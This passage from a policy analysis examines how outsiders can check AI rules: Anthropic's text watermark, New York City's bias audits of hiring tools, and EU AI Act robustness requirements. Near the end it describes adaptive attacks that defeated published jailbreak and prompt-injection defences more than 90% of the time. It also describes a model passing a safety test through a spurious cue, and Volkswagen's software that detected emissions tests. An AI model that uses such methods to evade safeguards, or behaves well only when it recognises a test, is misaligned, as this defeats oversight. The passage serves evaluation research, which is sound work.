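| Removal | It is trivial to remove, or impossible to remove | It probably survives light editing, but not a complete rewrite | Editing tests with Anthropic's own detector |

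Outsiders could fully check only Anthropic's assurance about hidden characters and extra tokens, and the checks that Nemecek and colleagues cite agree with it. The public method provides indirect evidence about quality and removal. In published tests, this type of watermark largely survived light edits, weakened when someone reworded the text, and did not survive translation. So both of the users' objections about removal were exaggerated, and they contradicted each other.

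The dispute over whether the watermark identifies users is much harder to resolve. The published version of SynthID-Text doesn't carry a message, such as an account number, though other watermarks can. But a company could give each customer a separate key and later trace a passage to a customer by checking which key matched, and the text would look no different. Anthropic denies that its watermark or key reveals anything about users, and there is no evidence that it does. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no outside experiment can confirm or refute this denial, because the answer depends on how the company manages its keys.

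That conclusion may be slightly too pessimistic. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, 2024) introduced tests that look for a watermark using only ordinary queries to a model. The tests found no strong evidence of one in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro at the time. Similar tests might be able to compare the answers two customers receive for signs of different keys. It is unclear whether this would work on current products, and it couldn't show what records a company keeps internally.

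### What a detected mark means

Even with a perfect detector, a watermark can indicate only that Claude probably took part in producing a passage, not whether it wrote the passage or heavily edited someone else's work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that a mark might appear in human writing that Claude had only proofread, formatted or translated.

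The risk is much greater for translation than for proofreading. If Claude corrects a few commas, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and there may be too few changes for a detector to notice. If a student wrote an essay in Polish and used Claude to translate it into English, Claude would choose every English word. The translation would then have a full watermark, and a teacher might take this as proof that Claude had written the essay.

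The absence of a mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The passage may be too short, or it may come from another company's model, and Anthropic's detector can detect only Anthropic's mark.

### Who can use the detectors

In its August explanation, Anthropic promised to offer a text detector soon. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is now in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, and so can some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Ordinary readers can't use the detector, and the public web page checks only files.

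Google's public checker accepts images, video and audio but not text, according to an October 2026 check by the agency Opace. Axios reported that OpenAI's marking efforts in August focused mainly on images and audio. The public therefore still had no official way to check whether a paragraph came from Claude or Gemini, although Anthropic and Google say they watermark text.

The code of practice allows this restriction, with good reason. A suspicious teacher or employer could do a lot of harm with a detector that has the error rates Nemecek and colleagues measured. But the code also defines marking as effective when people can access and understand the detection results, and an ordinary reader can't access them.

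The preview improves on the situation in early September, when Nemecek and colleagues were writing. Independent researchers who gain access could measure how often the detector finds edited passages and how often it flags human writing that Claude has polished. They would learn more if the detector reported a score instead of "detected" or "not detected". On its help page, Anthropic lists which models have the watermark and warns that some older ones may not apply it reliably under certain settings, but it doesn't give error rates.

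Without figures like these, a provider has an incentive to make its watermark faint. As with visible labels, customers may dislike the mark, while better detection would mostly benefit strangers who read the text later. A faint watermark costs about as little to add as a strong one and causes fewer complaints, and the public can't tell the two apart. There is no evidence that any particular company has weakened its watermark for this reason, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if one had.

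Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies. First, companies could publish matched outputs along with a detector that reports scores. Second, they could disclose their settings. The other three need cooperation beyond a single company: accredited audits, a shared test protocol, and a common way to query different companies' detectors.

The code already partly addresses the last of these. Signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service or a readable signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use. Fact-checkers would then no longer have to try each company's detector in turn. However, a company could meet this requirement without publishing any error rates.

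## New York City's published bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the figures from their yearly bias audits, whereas providers of watermarks can keep their error rates private. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), New York became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms when enforcement began in July 2023. Researchers have since collected more than a hundred of these audits, so it is possible to check what the rule has produced.

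### Who has to do what

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to assess people for jobs or promotions at a New York office, including fully remote jobs attached to such an office. According to the city's guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers early screening as well as the final decision. It does not cover searching a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied.

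The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence.

An employer with such a tool has to do the following:

- Make sure that an independent auditor has completed a bias audit within the past year.
- Post a summary of the latest results on its website, or link to one.
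- Tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses.

The notice can go in a job advertisement, letter or email, or on a general careers page. It must explain how to request an accommodation that other laws require, but Local Law 144 itself gives candidates no right to have a person assess them instead.

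Auditors can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. A vendor may hire an auditor for its own tool and pass the results to its customers, but the employer remains responsible.

### The impact ratio

The audit is mostly simple arithmetic. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 100 of the men and 80 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so for women it is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Auditors repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median.

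Under the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. This rule of thumb does not settle whether an employer has discriminated.

Local Law 144 doesn't use the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. An employer whose audit reports an impact ratio of 0.3 can post the result and keep using the tool without violating this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a separate agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's anti-discrimination law.

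The law's supporters expected publicity, rather than a pass mark, to make hiring tools fairer. Job seekers could avoid employers with unfair tools, which would push employers and vendors toward fairer ones. This works only if the audits exist, people find them, and the figures describe the tool that assesses the applicant.

### A missing audit may be perfectly legal

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students pose as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. Eighteen employers (5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice.

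The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some employers may not have used such a tool. Others may have sent their notices by email or put the audit where the students didn't find it. Many could have decided that the law did not cover their software.

Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers a tool, because coverage depends on how much weight they give it. Applicants and researchers can't see that weight. Suppose two companies buy the same scoring software. One gives the score a weight of 40% and gives experience and an interview 30% each. The law covers this use because the score counts for more than any other factor. The other company weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule the rest, so it doesn't need an audit.

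Outsiders can count the employers that comply with New York City's law but not the ones that break it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Cookie researchers could count missing "reject" buttons because they could see which sites set trackers. A missing bias audit is more like a missing AI label, because outsiders can't see whether one was required.

An employer can also comply by dropping the tool, but its website would then show no audit, just as it might if the employer were violating the law. An employer with a bad audit result could give the tool less weight until the law no longer applies. This may help applicants, but it removes the worst results from public view.

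Employers have a financial reason to publish nothing. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 every day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so the real maximum is unclear. But a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit could supply evidence for one. No federal agency has promised to protect employers from liability for what they disclose. In the earlier cost model, this legal exposure raises the cost of complying, and the expected penalty is small if few employers are caught. For example, a 1% chance of paying $547,500 is an expected penalty of $5,475.

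### What the published audits report

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues gathered every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for stricter rules on hiring software. The team of six spent hundreds of hours on this, partly because the city has no central collection of audits. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. The reports came from only 31 organisations, some of them vendors.

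In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the ratios in their smaller set of reports were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. A full audit covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their combinations, so it may contain 20 or more ratios. If each of 20 ratios independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of finding at least one would be 56%.

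One low ratio is fairly weak evidence of a biased tool because some groups are small. In a group of ten applicants, selecting one more raises the rate by ten percentage points. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, where groups are smaller. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants. Gerchick and colleagues saw fewer clear patterns in the rest.

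High ratios don't prove that most hiring tools are fair either. Employers with good results have more reason to publish them, and Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8. Still, many published audits contain figures that an employer would presumably prefer to hide and that the public would not normally have seen before the law.

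### When applicants' race or sex is unknown

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the city doesn't allow auditors to infer it. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios and report how many there were. In the Gerchick study, 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for more than half.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest ratios that each group could have. Suppose a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and there are *x* applicants whose group is unknown. If all *x* belong to this group, its true selection rate must satisfy:

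s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit applies if it selected all of them. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives limits on the impact ratio.

In the earlier example, the tool selected 80 of 200 women and half of the men. Suppose there were also 100 applicants of unknown sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected all of them, the women's selection rate would be 80 / 300, or about 27%, and their impact ratio would be 0.53. If the tool selected all of them, the women's rate would be 180 / 300, or 60%, which is 1.2 times the men's rate. Women would then be the most selected group, so a proper audit would report an impact ratio of 1 for women and 0.83 for men.

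An audit that reports 0.8 is therefore compatible with a large disadvantage for women or with a modest advantage. The range depends heavily on how many of the unknown applicants are women:

| Women among the 100 unknown applicants | Lowest possible ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50, the same share as among known applicants | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 1.20 |

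These figures keep the men's selection rate at 50%, as the researchers' method does for whichever group comes top.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, an assumption they acknowledge is unlikely to hold in practice. The figure fell to 28% when they instead divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants. Both percentages describe worst cases, so they do not estimate how many tools are biased. They do show that a published ratio of 0.85 or 0.9 can be misleading when it leaves out many applicants.

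### Random scores and other people's applicants

Auditors are supposed to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real candidates. If there are too few records for a statistically meaningful audit, they can use test data instead. The city set no requirements for test data, except an explanation of where it came from, to leave room for good practice to develop.

About 16% of the reports used test data, some of it useless. Some audits used scores from a random number generator. If the generator draws from the same range for every group, the impact ratios will be close to 1 regardless of how the real tool behaves. Other test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. Such audits have the right table and headings, but the numbers may have nothing to do with the tool.

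Audits that use real data can also mislead, because employers that use the same tool can pool their records for one audit, even if they hire for different kinds of job. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at one employer, a ratio of 0.5. At nine other employers combined, it selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled ratio is 0.95, and all ten employers can post it. An applicant to the first employer would have no way to find out that the tool selects women there half as often as men.

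The city limits the use of pooled data by requiring employers to contribute their own data, unless they are using the tool for the first time. But a small contribution is enough, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. They also found identical results in reports from different companies, including JetBlue, Pfizer and Citizens, which used tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling may explain this, but the reports did not make it clear.

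Another weakness of the scoring rate is that employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. If 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and these are 15 men and five women, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.33. The audit would not have to include this second ratio.

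### Breaches and lawful audits that say little

Only some of these faults break the law, and a fine can address only those. The table sorts the main findings of Gerchick and colleagues according to the city's guidance.

| Finding | Position under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| 86% of audits gave no date when the employer began using the tool | Breach, unless the employer published the date elsewhere |
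| 54% had an impact ratio above 1 | Conflicts with the definition, though auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison |
| 12 of the 25 reports from 2023 had no successor that the team could find in 2024 | Breach only if the employer went on using the tool |
| 53% had an impact ratio below 0.8 | Lawful |
| 62% did not identify the job | Lawful |
| Some employers or auditors posted a new audit over the old one | Lawful |
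| Some audits used random scores | Apparently lawful, if real data was too scarce and the summary explained the source |

The researchers attribute only a small share of the problems to violations. An employer could fix every breach in the table and still publish an audit that gives applicants almost no useful information. This supports Coglianese and Crum's view that the rule itself is sometimes at fault.

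Some companies also claimed more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that an audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version of the audit apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor marked tools as "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The law has no pass mark, so "passed" meant only that the tool had met standards the auditor chose.

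### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

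Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the 17 problems the Comptroller described as potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports in the Gerchick study and so has a commercial interest in the law. The 17 problems may involve fewer than 17 companies. If all 17 are actual violations and include the one the city found, the city's review caught about 6% of them.

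The department had a formal workbook for investigations and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but it used neither for these reviews. The low detection rate therefore had more to do with how carefully the department read public documents than with hidden algorithms.

The 32 companies came from lists of published audits that Cornell University and the ACLU had compiled, so both the city and the state were checking employers that had posted something. Neither result shows how many employers failed to post a required audit.

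The department relied mostly on complaints to find those employers. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's public helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. Seventy-five percent of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

A candidate would struggle to make a useful complaint even if the calls got through. Under the city's guidance, a complaint should include the name and type of the tool. Someone who never received a notice is unlikely to know either, or even that a tool was used.

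Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council in June 2025 that there had been few complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she also said that her agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for this law. The agency preferred to educate employers first. In reply to the Comptroller, the department argued that there was no evidence of widespread violations. However, most test complaints were misdirected, so the low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance.

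The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, track whether audits are up to date, and consult technical experts. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had found. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

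### A tougher department in 2026

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner around the start of 2026, and the city's new mayor has expanded the department's budget and staff. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws as part of the city's AI strategy, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

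It is still unclear whether this will extend to Local Law 144. The department waited for complaints partly because its resources were limited, and that reason is now weaker. The law's duties seem unchanged. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described a yearly audit, a posted summary and a notice. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

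### Why auditors and employers find the law difficult

Audits can be poor even when everyone acts in good faith. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who conduct these audits. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the interviews, auditors often had serious trouble getting the data they needed. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor usually trains and runs the model, and the city has no power over a vendor based elsewhere. An employer may therefore be responsible for a tool that neither it nor its auditor can examine.

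The auditors in Groves and colleagues' study also worried that vague rules would let dishonest companies pick favourable data or comply in ways that defeat the law's purpose. Vague rules are a problem for honest companies too. 54% of audits had a ratio above 1, which suggests that auditors disagreed even on the law's central calculation. An employer that wants to comply must also decide whether a tool "substantially assists" its managers, who may each use it differently.

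Careful auditors are also at a commercial disadvantage. Employers and vendors choose the auditor, and there is no minimum standard for test data. An auditor who insists on complete records will probably charge more than one who generates random scores, and an employer can meet the duty to publish with either report. The independence rules exclude an auditor who owns shares in the vendor, but they don't stop a client from seeking out the least demanding auditor.

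### Proposed repairs

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws, several of which would cost very little. A city could collect all the audits on one website, require a standard machine-readable format, and make employers keep old audits online. Researchers would no longer need hundreds of hours to find the documents, and an employer couldn't quietly replace a bad result with a better one.

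Other recommendations would have auditors cover more groups, such as older and disabled applicants, report results at the cut-offs employers actually use, and explain how they combined data from different companies. Auditors would also get better access to the tools, an issue that comes up again for auditors of frontier models.

Auditors could also report how often the tool selected applicants of unknown race or sex, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. This would be easy because the tool's decisions are on record, and it would add only one line to a table. Suppose the tool in the earlier example had selected 45 of the 100 unknown applicants. The figures could then be missing at most 45 selected women and 55 rejected women. The possible range for the women's impact ratio would shrink from between 0.53 and 1.2 to between 0.63 and 1.02, which is still wide.

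The most demanding proposal would require employers to register a compliant audit with the regulator before they use a tool. This would make late and missing audits easier to spot among employers that accept that the law covers them. It would not solve null compliance, because an employer that considers its tool exempt would not register it. To fix that, the city would also have to narrow employers' discretion, for example by covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer gives it. More employers would then have to pay for audits of tools that matter little to their decisions.

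Illinois has chosen a different kind of rule. Since January 2026, it has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to notify employees. The prohibition targets the outcome directly, but someone still has to measure that outcome. Cunningham and Witt report that in June the state postponed work on its detailed rules for the notices.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, relies on notices and doesn't require bias audits. However, courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. Employers would not have to publish their test results, so job seekers would learn less than they are supposed to in New York. But an employer that used its tests as a defence would need figures that could withstand questions from the other side's lawyers, so random scores would be of little help.

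## Robustness requirements for high-risk AI systems

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, but it does not specify a formula, test or minimum score for any of these. New York's hiring law at least specifies the ratio that auditors must calculate.

### What Article 15 demands

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. If it keeps learning while in use, its provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs.

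The system must also withstand outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change what it does. Where appropriate, providers must guard against poisoned training data, attempts to extract confidential information, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model make mistakes.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines what the Act's robustness wording leaves undefined. One problem is that "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" suggest different standards. An appropriate level sounds like one that a provider may weigh against cost, while "as possible" sounds like a demand to do everything that can be done. A provider budgeting for compliance can't tell which standard applies.

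The Act also leaves the choice of metric open. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 benefit claims are fraudulent. A system that never flags anything is right about the other 990, so its provider could truthfully declare an accuracy of 99%. The Act requires providers to state their accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions for use, so an alert customer could at least notice that the figure is misleading.

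### Late standards and later deadlines

Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the harmonised standards that are supposed to supply the missing detail. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission reviews each finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. A provider that follows a cited standard gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it has met the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

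The first standard published in support of the AI Act covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it enters into force. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so a provider could follow it fully and still sell a system that isn't robust.

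Robustness is much further behind. Work on a robustness standard began only on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, which lists no draft. DIN gives the same start date for a companion standard on accuracy. The two seem to replace a joint project that DIN says began in May 2025. Cybersecurity is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from May, has gone out to national members for comment.

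Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, lists a published international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Engineers can use the series today, but it gives them no presumption of conformity under the AI Act unless the Commission cites it.

The standards bodies have tried to speed up their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip its final vote if it does well in the comment round. Comments from that round are then held until the next edition.

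The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also postponed the high-risk rules. For uses that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, the deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble gives the late standards as one of the main reasons.

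Systems already on the market get a further exemption. A provider that lawfully sells a single unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting Article 15, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Providers therefore have a reason to release early and to put off significant redesigns, even ones that would make the system more robust.

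### Who assesses the system

A provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it. The table combines the assessment routes in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the changes the European Parliament and Council made in July.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
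| Biometric systems | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in regulated products | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out such assessments. The Commission can adopt common specifications when standards are missing. If neither exists for robustness by December 2027, makers of biometric systems will have to go to a notified body, while makers of hiring tools may assess their own systems with or without a standard.

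artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out what self-assessment involves. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system satisfies the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. These are mostly checks of documents. Article 9 separately requires testing against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, but the provider chooses the metrics and the thresholds.

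A provider in a listed area can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules. Similar discretion made compliance in New York impossible to count. But the EU provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, which gives inspectors records to start from.

There are decent arguments for self-assessment. Providers know their systems better than anyone, and a duty to use outside assessors would achieve little if there were too few competent ones. The Act also lets the Commission require assessment by notified bodies for more of the listed uses if internal control works badly.

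### The CE marking

Once the assessment is complete, the provider affixes the CE marking, which also appears on toys and phone chargers. The marking indicates that the provider considers the system to conform to the law, according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 48 CE marking*. It is meant to let compliant systems move freely within the EU, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 129*. Software can carry a digital version that users reach through its interface.

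The CE marking is a visible sign of a hidden property, robustness. A customer can check for the marking in seconds, but nobody could check robustness that way. On a hiring tool, however, the marking means only that the provider has assessed and approved its own system. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the letters, according to the European Commission's *Article 48*. Buyers who know this can tell the two kinds of marking apart, but most presumably don't.

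Putting the marking on a system that doesn't conform is illegal, and authorities can investigate and fine the provider. But to win a case over robustness, an authority would have to show that the system fell short of an "appropriate" level, which is hard while no standard describes that level.

### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a provider does test its system properly, runs 1,000 trials and sees no failures. How robust is it?

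If the system fails with probability p on each use, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that it is. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the provider would need about three million trials without a failure.

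This guarantee is useful and requires no understanding of how the system works inside, but it holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 1,000 trials are ten situations, each reworded a hundred times, and the rewordings of each situation all succeed or fail together, then n is closer to 10 and the bound is 26%.

The bound also fails when the inputs change. A hiring tool might misread every scanned CV. If one CV in 1,000 is a scan at the company where the provider tests the tool, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no scans, and the tool then passes without a fault. If the provider sells it to an employer that receives a fifth of its applications on paper and scans them, the tool will misread 200,000 CVs per million, although the test appeared to rule out a failure rate above 3,000 per million.

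An attacker is a greater threat than an unlucky change of customers, because an attacker looks for inputs that fail. If only one input in a billion defeats a system, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but someone who finds it another way can use it every time and share it with others. The failure rate under attack depends on how hard such inputs are to find, and testing a random sample of ordinary inputs reveals almost nothing about that. Random testing can therefore support a claim about the errors and faults covered by Article 15, but not about the attackers it covers.

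### Defences that failed when others tested them

To measure resistance to attack, somebody has to attack. The research record shows how much depends on who does it.

The early cases involved image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Many teams published defences and reported high robustness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detection methods they examined. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on hiding the signal that standard attacks use to find a weakness, without removing the weakness itself. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past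 all 13 defences they selected, even though researchers by then knew to test against attackers who understood the defence.

The same pattern has appeared with language models. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safety rules, and a prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads. Most of the defences' original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, using both automated search and human effort, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They also drew on a contest with over 500 participants, who together beat every defence they faced.

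These figures apply to a determined attacker who has time and computing power, and who can fail repeatedly but needs to succeed only once. They probably overstate the danger to a commercial product that combines several defences and blocks accounts that keep probing. They are also a year old and provide little evidence about accidental errors. But the gap between "almost never" and "more than 90%" is far too large to be chance. The original tests had mostly used a fixed list of known attacks, or weak attacks designed without the defence in mind, and a provider assessing itself under Article 15 could easily do the same.

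### Passing a fixed test in good faith

All of these failures can happen without anyone cheating. A team builds a defence, tests it against the known attacks, adjusts it when some succeed, and repeats this until the known attacks stop working. The resulting system may be robust, or it may have merely learned to recognise those attacks, and its score would be the same in either case.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot in a children's toy. A regulator tests whether the chatbot refuses dangerous requests, using three dangerous requests and three harmless ones. By accident, all the dangerous requests contain the word "help" and none of the harmless ones do. A model that refuses whenever it sees "help" gets full marks, but then answers a dangerous request that doesn't contain the word.

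An irrelevant yes-or-no feature has a 1 in 64 chance of matching the right answers to six yes-or-no questions. If a model could draw on 10,000 such features, about 156 would match by luck. With 20 questions, the expected number falls to about 0.01, so pure coincidences become unlikely. But a longer test doesn't remove patterns that run through all of its questions. For example, the dangerous requests may all share a style because the same few people wrote them.

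Reporting can also mislead without anyone intending it. A system with a true failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. If a team runs 20 such tests during a project, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show no failures, and people will remember that one when they write the documentation.

### The crash-test argument

Stanovsky and colleagues draw from this the much stronger conclusion that no benchmark can establish in advance that a deep learning system is safe. They start with technologies that regulators test successfully, where a causal theory connects the test to later use. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because the force of an impact falls with the deceleration. Drug trials similarly rely on biological theory to decide which patients to include and to predict how others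 will respond.

Deep learning has no such theory, they argue. A model picks up whatever patterns happen to predict its training data and stores them across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, so its behaviour on one input can't be used to predict its behaviour on the next. Full disclosure of the training data and design wouldn't help. Mathematical proof wouldn't help for now either, because checking even a simple property of a large model for every possible input takes more computation than is feasible.

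They answer the objection that cars and drugs also fail unexpectedly by arguing that those failures lead scientists to correct the theory, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct. In response to the suggestion that regulators could build benchmarks from real user interactions, they argue that developers would keep modifying their models until the models passed, which would bring back the accidental patterns even if the benchmarks were hidden.

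The diagnosis is good, but some prediction is possible without a theory. The failure-rate bound from a random sample of real uses holds for similar uses whether or not anyone can explain the results. Doctors have relied on some drugs for decades before learning how they worked, because trials had shown that they did. The theory behind crash tests also has more exceptions than the example suggests. The US road safety regulator attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes, which a car fit for higher speeds was supposed to handle. The argument is strongest for changed conditions and deliberate attacks, which random sampling doesn't cover.

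Stanovsky and colleagues propose an alternative that would replace much of a property rule with visible duties. Where a malfunction would be too grave, a human would have to oversee and answer for every decision, however well the model scored. In other cases, products would carry warning labels like those on cigarettes. They acknowledge that the human might become a "rubber stamp", which would be a familiar form of superficial compliance.

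### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Understanding the causes of what a test measures is not enough to make the test trustworthy. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, even though engineers understand how a diesel engine forms nitrogen oxides and how to remove them from the exhaust, and so had reason to expect that a car that was clean in the laboratory would be reasonably clean on the road.

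In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected the official emissions test. The software used clues such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and turned them down in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

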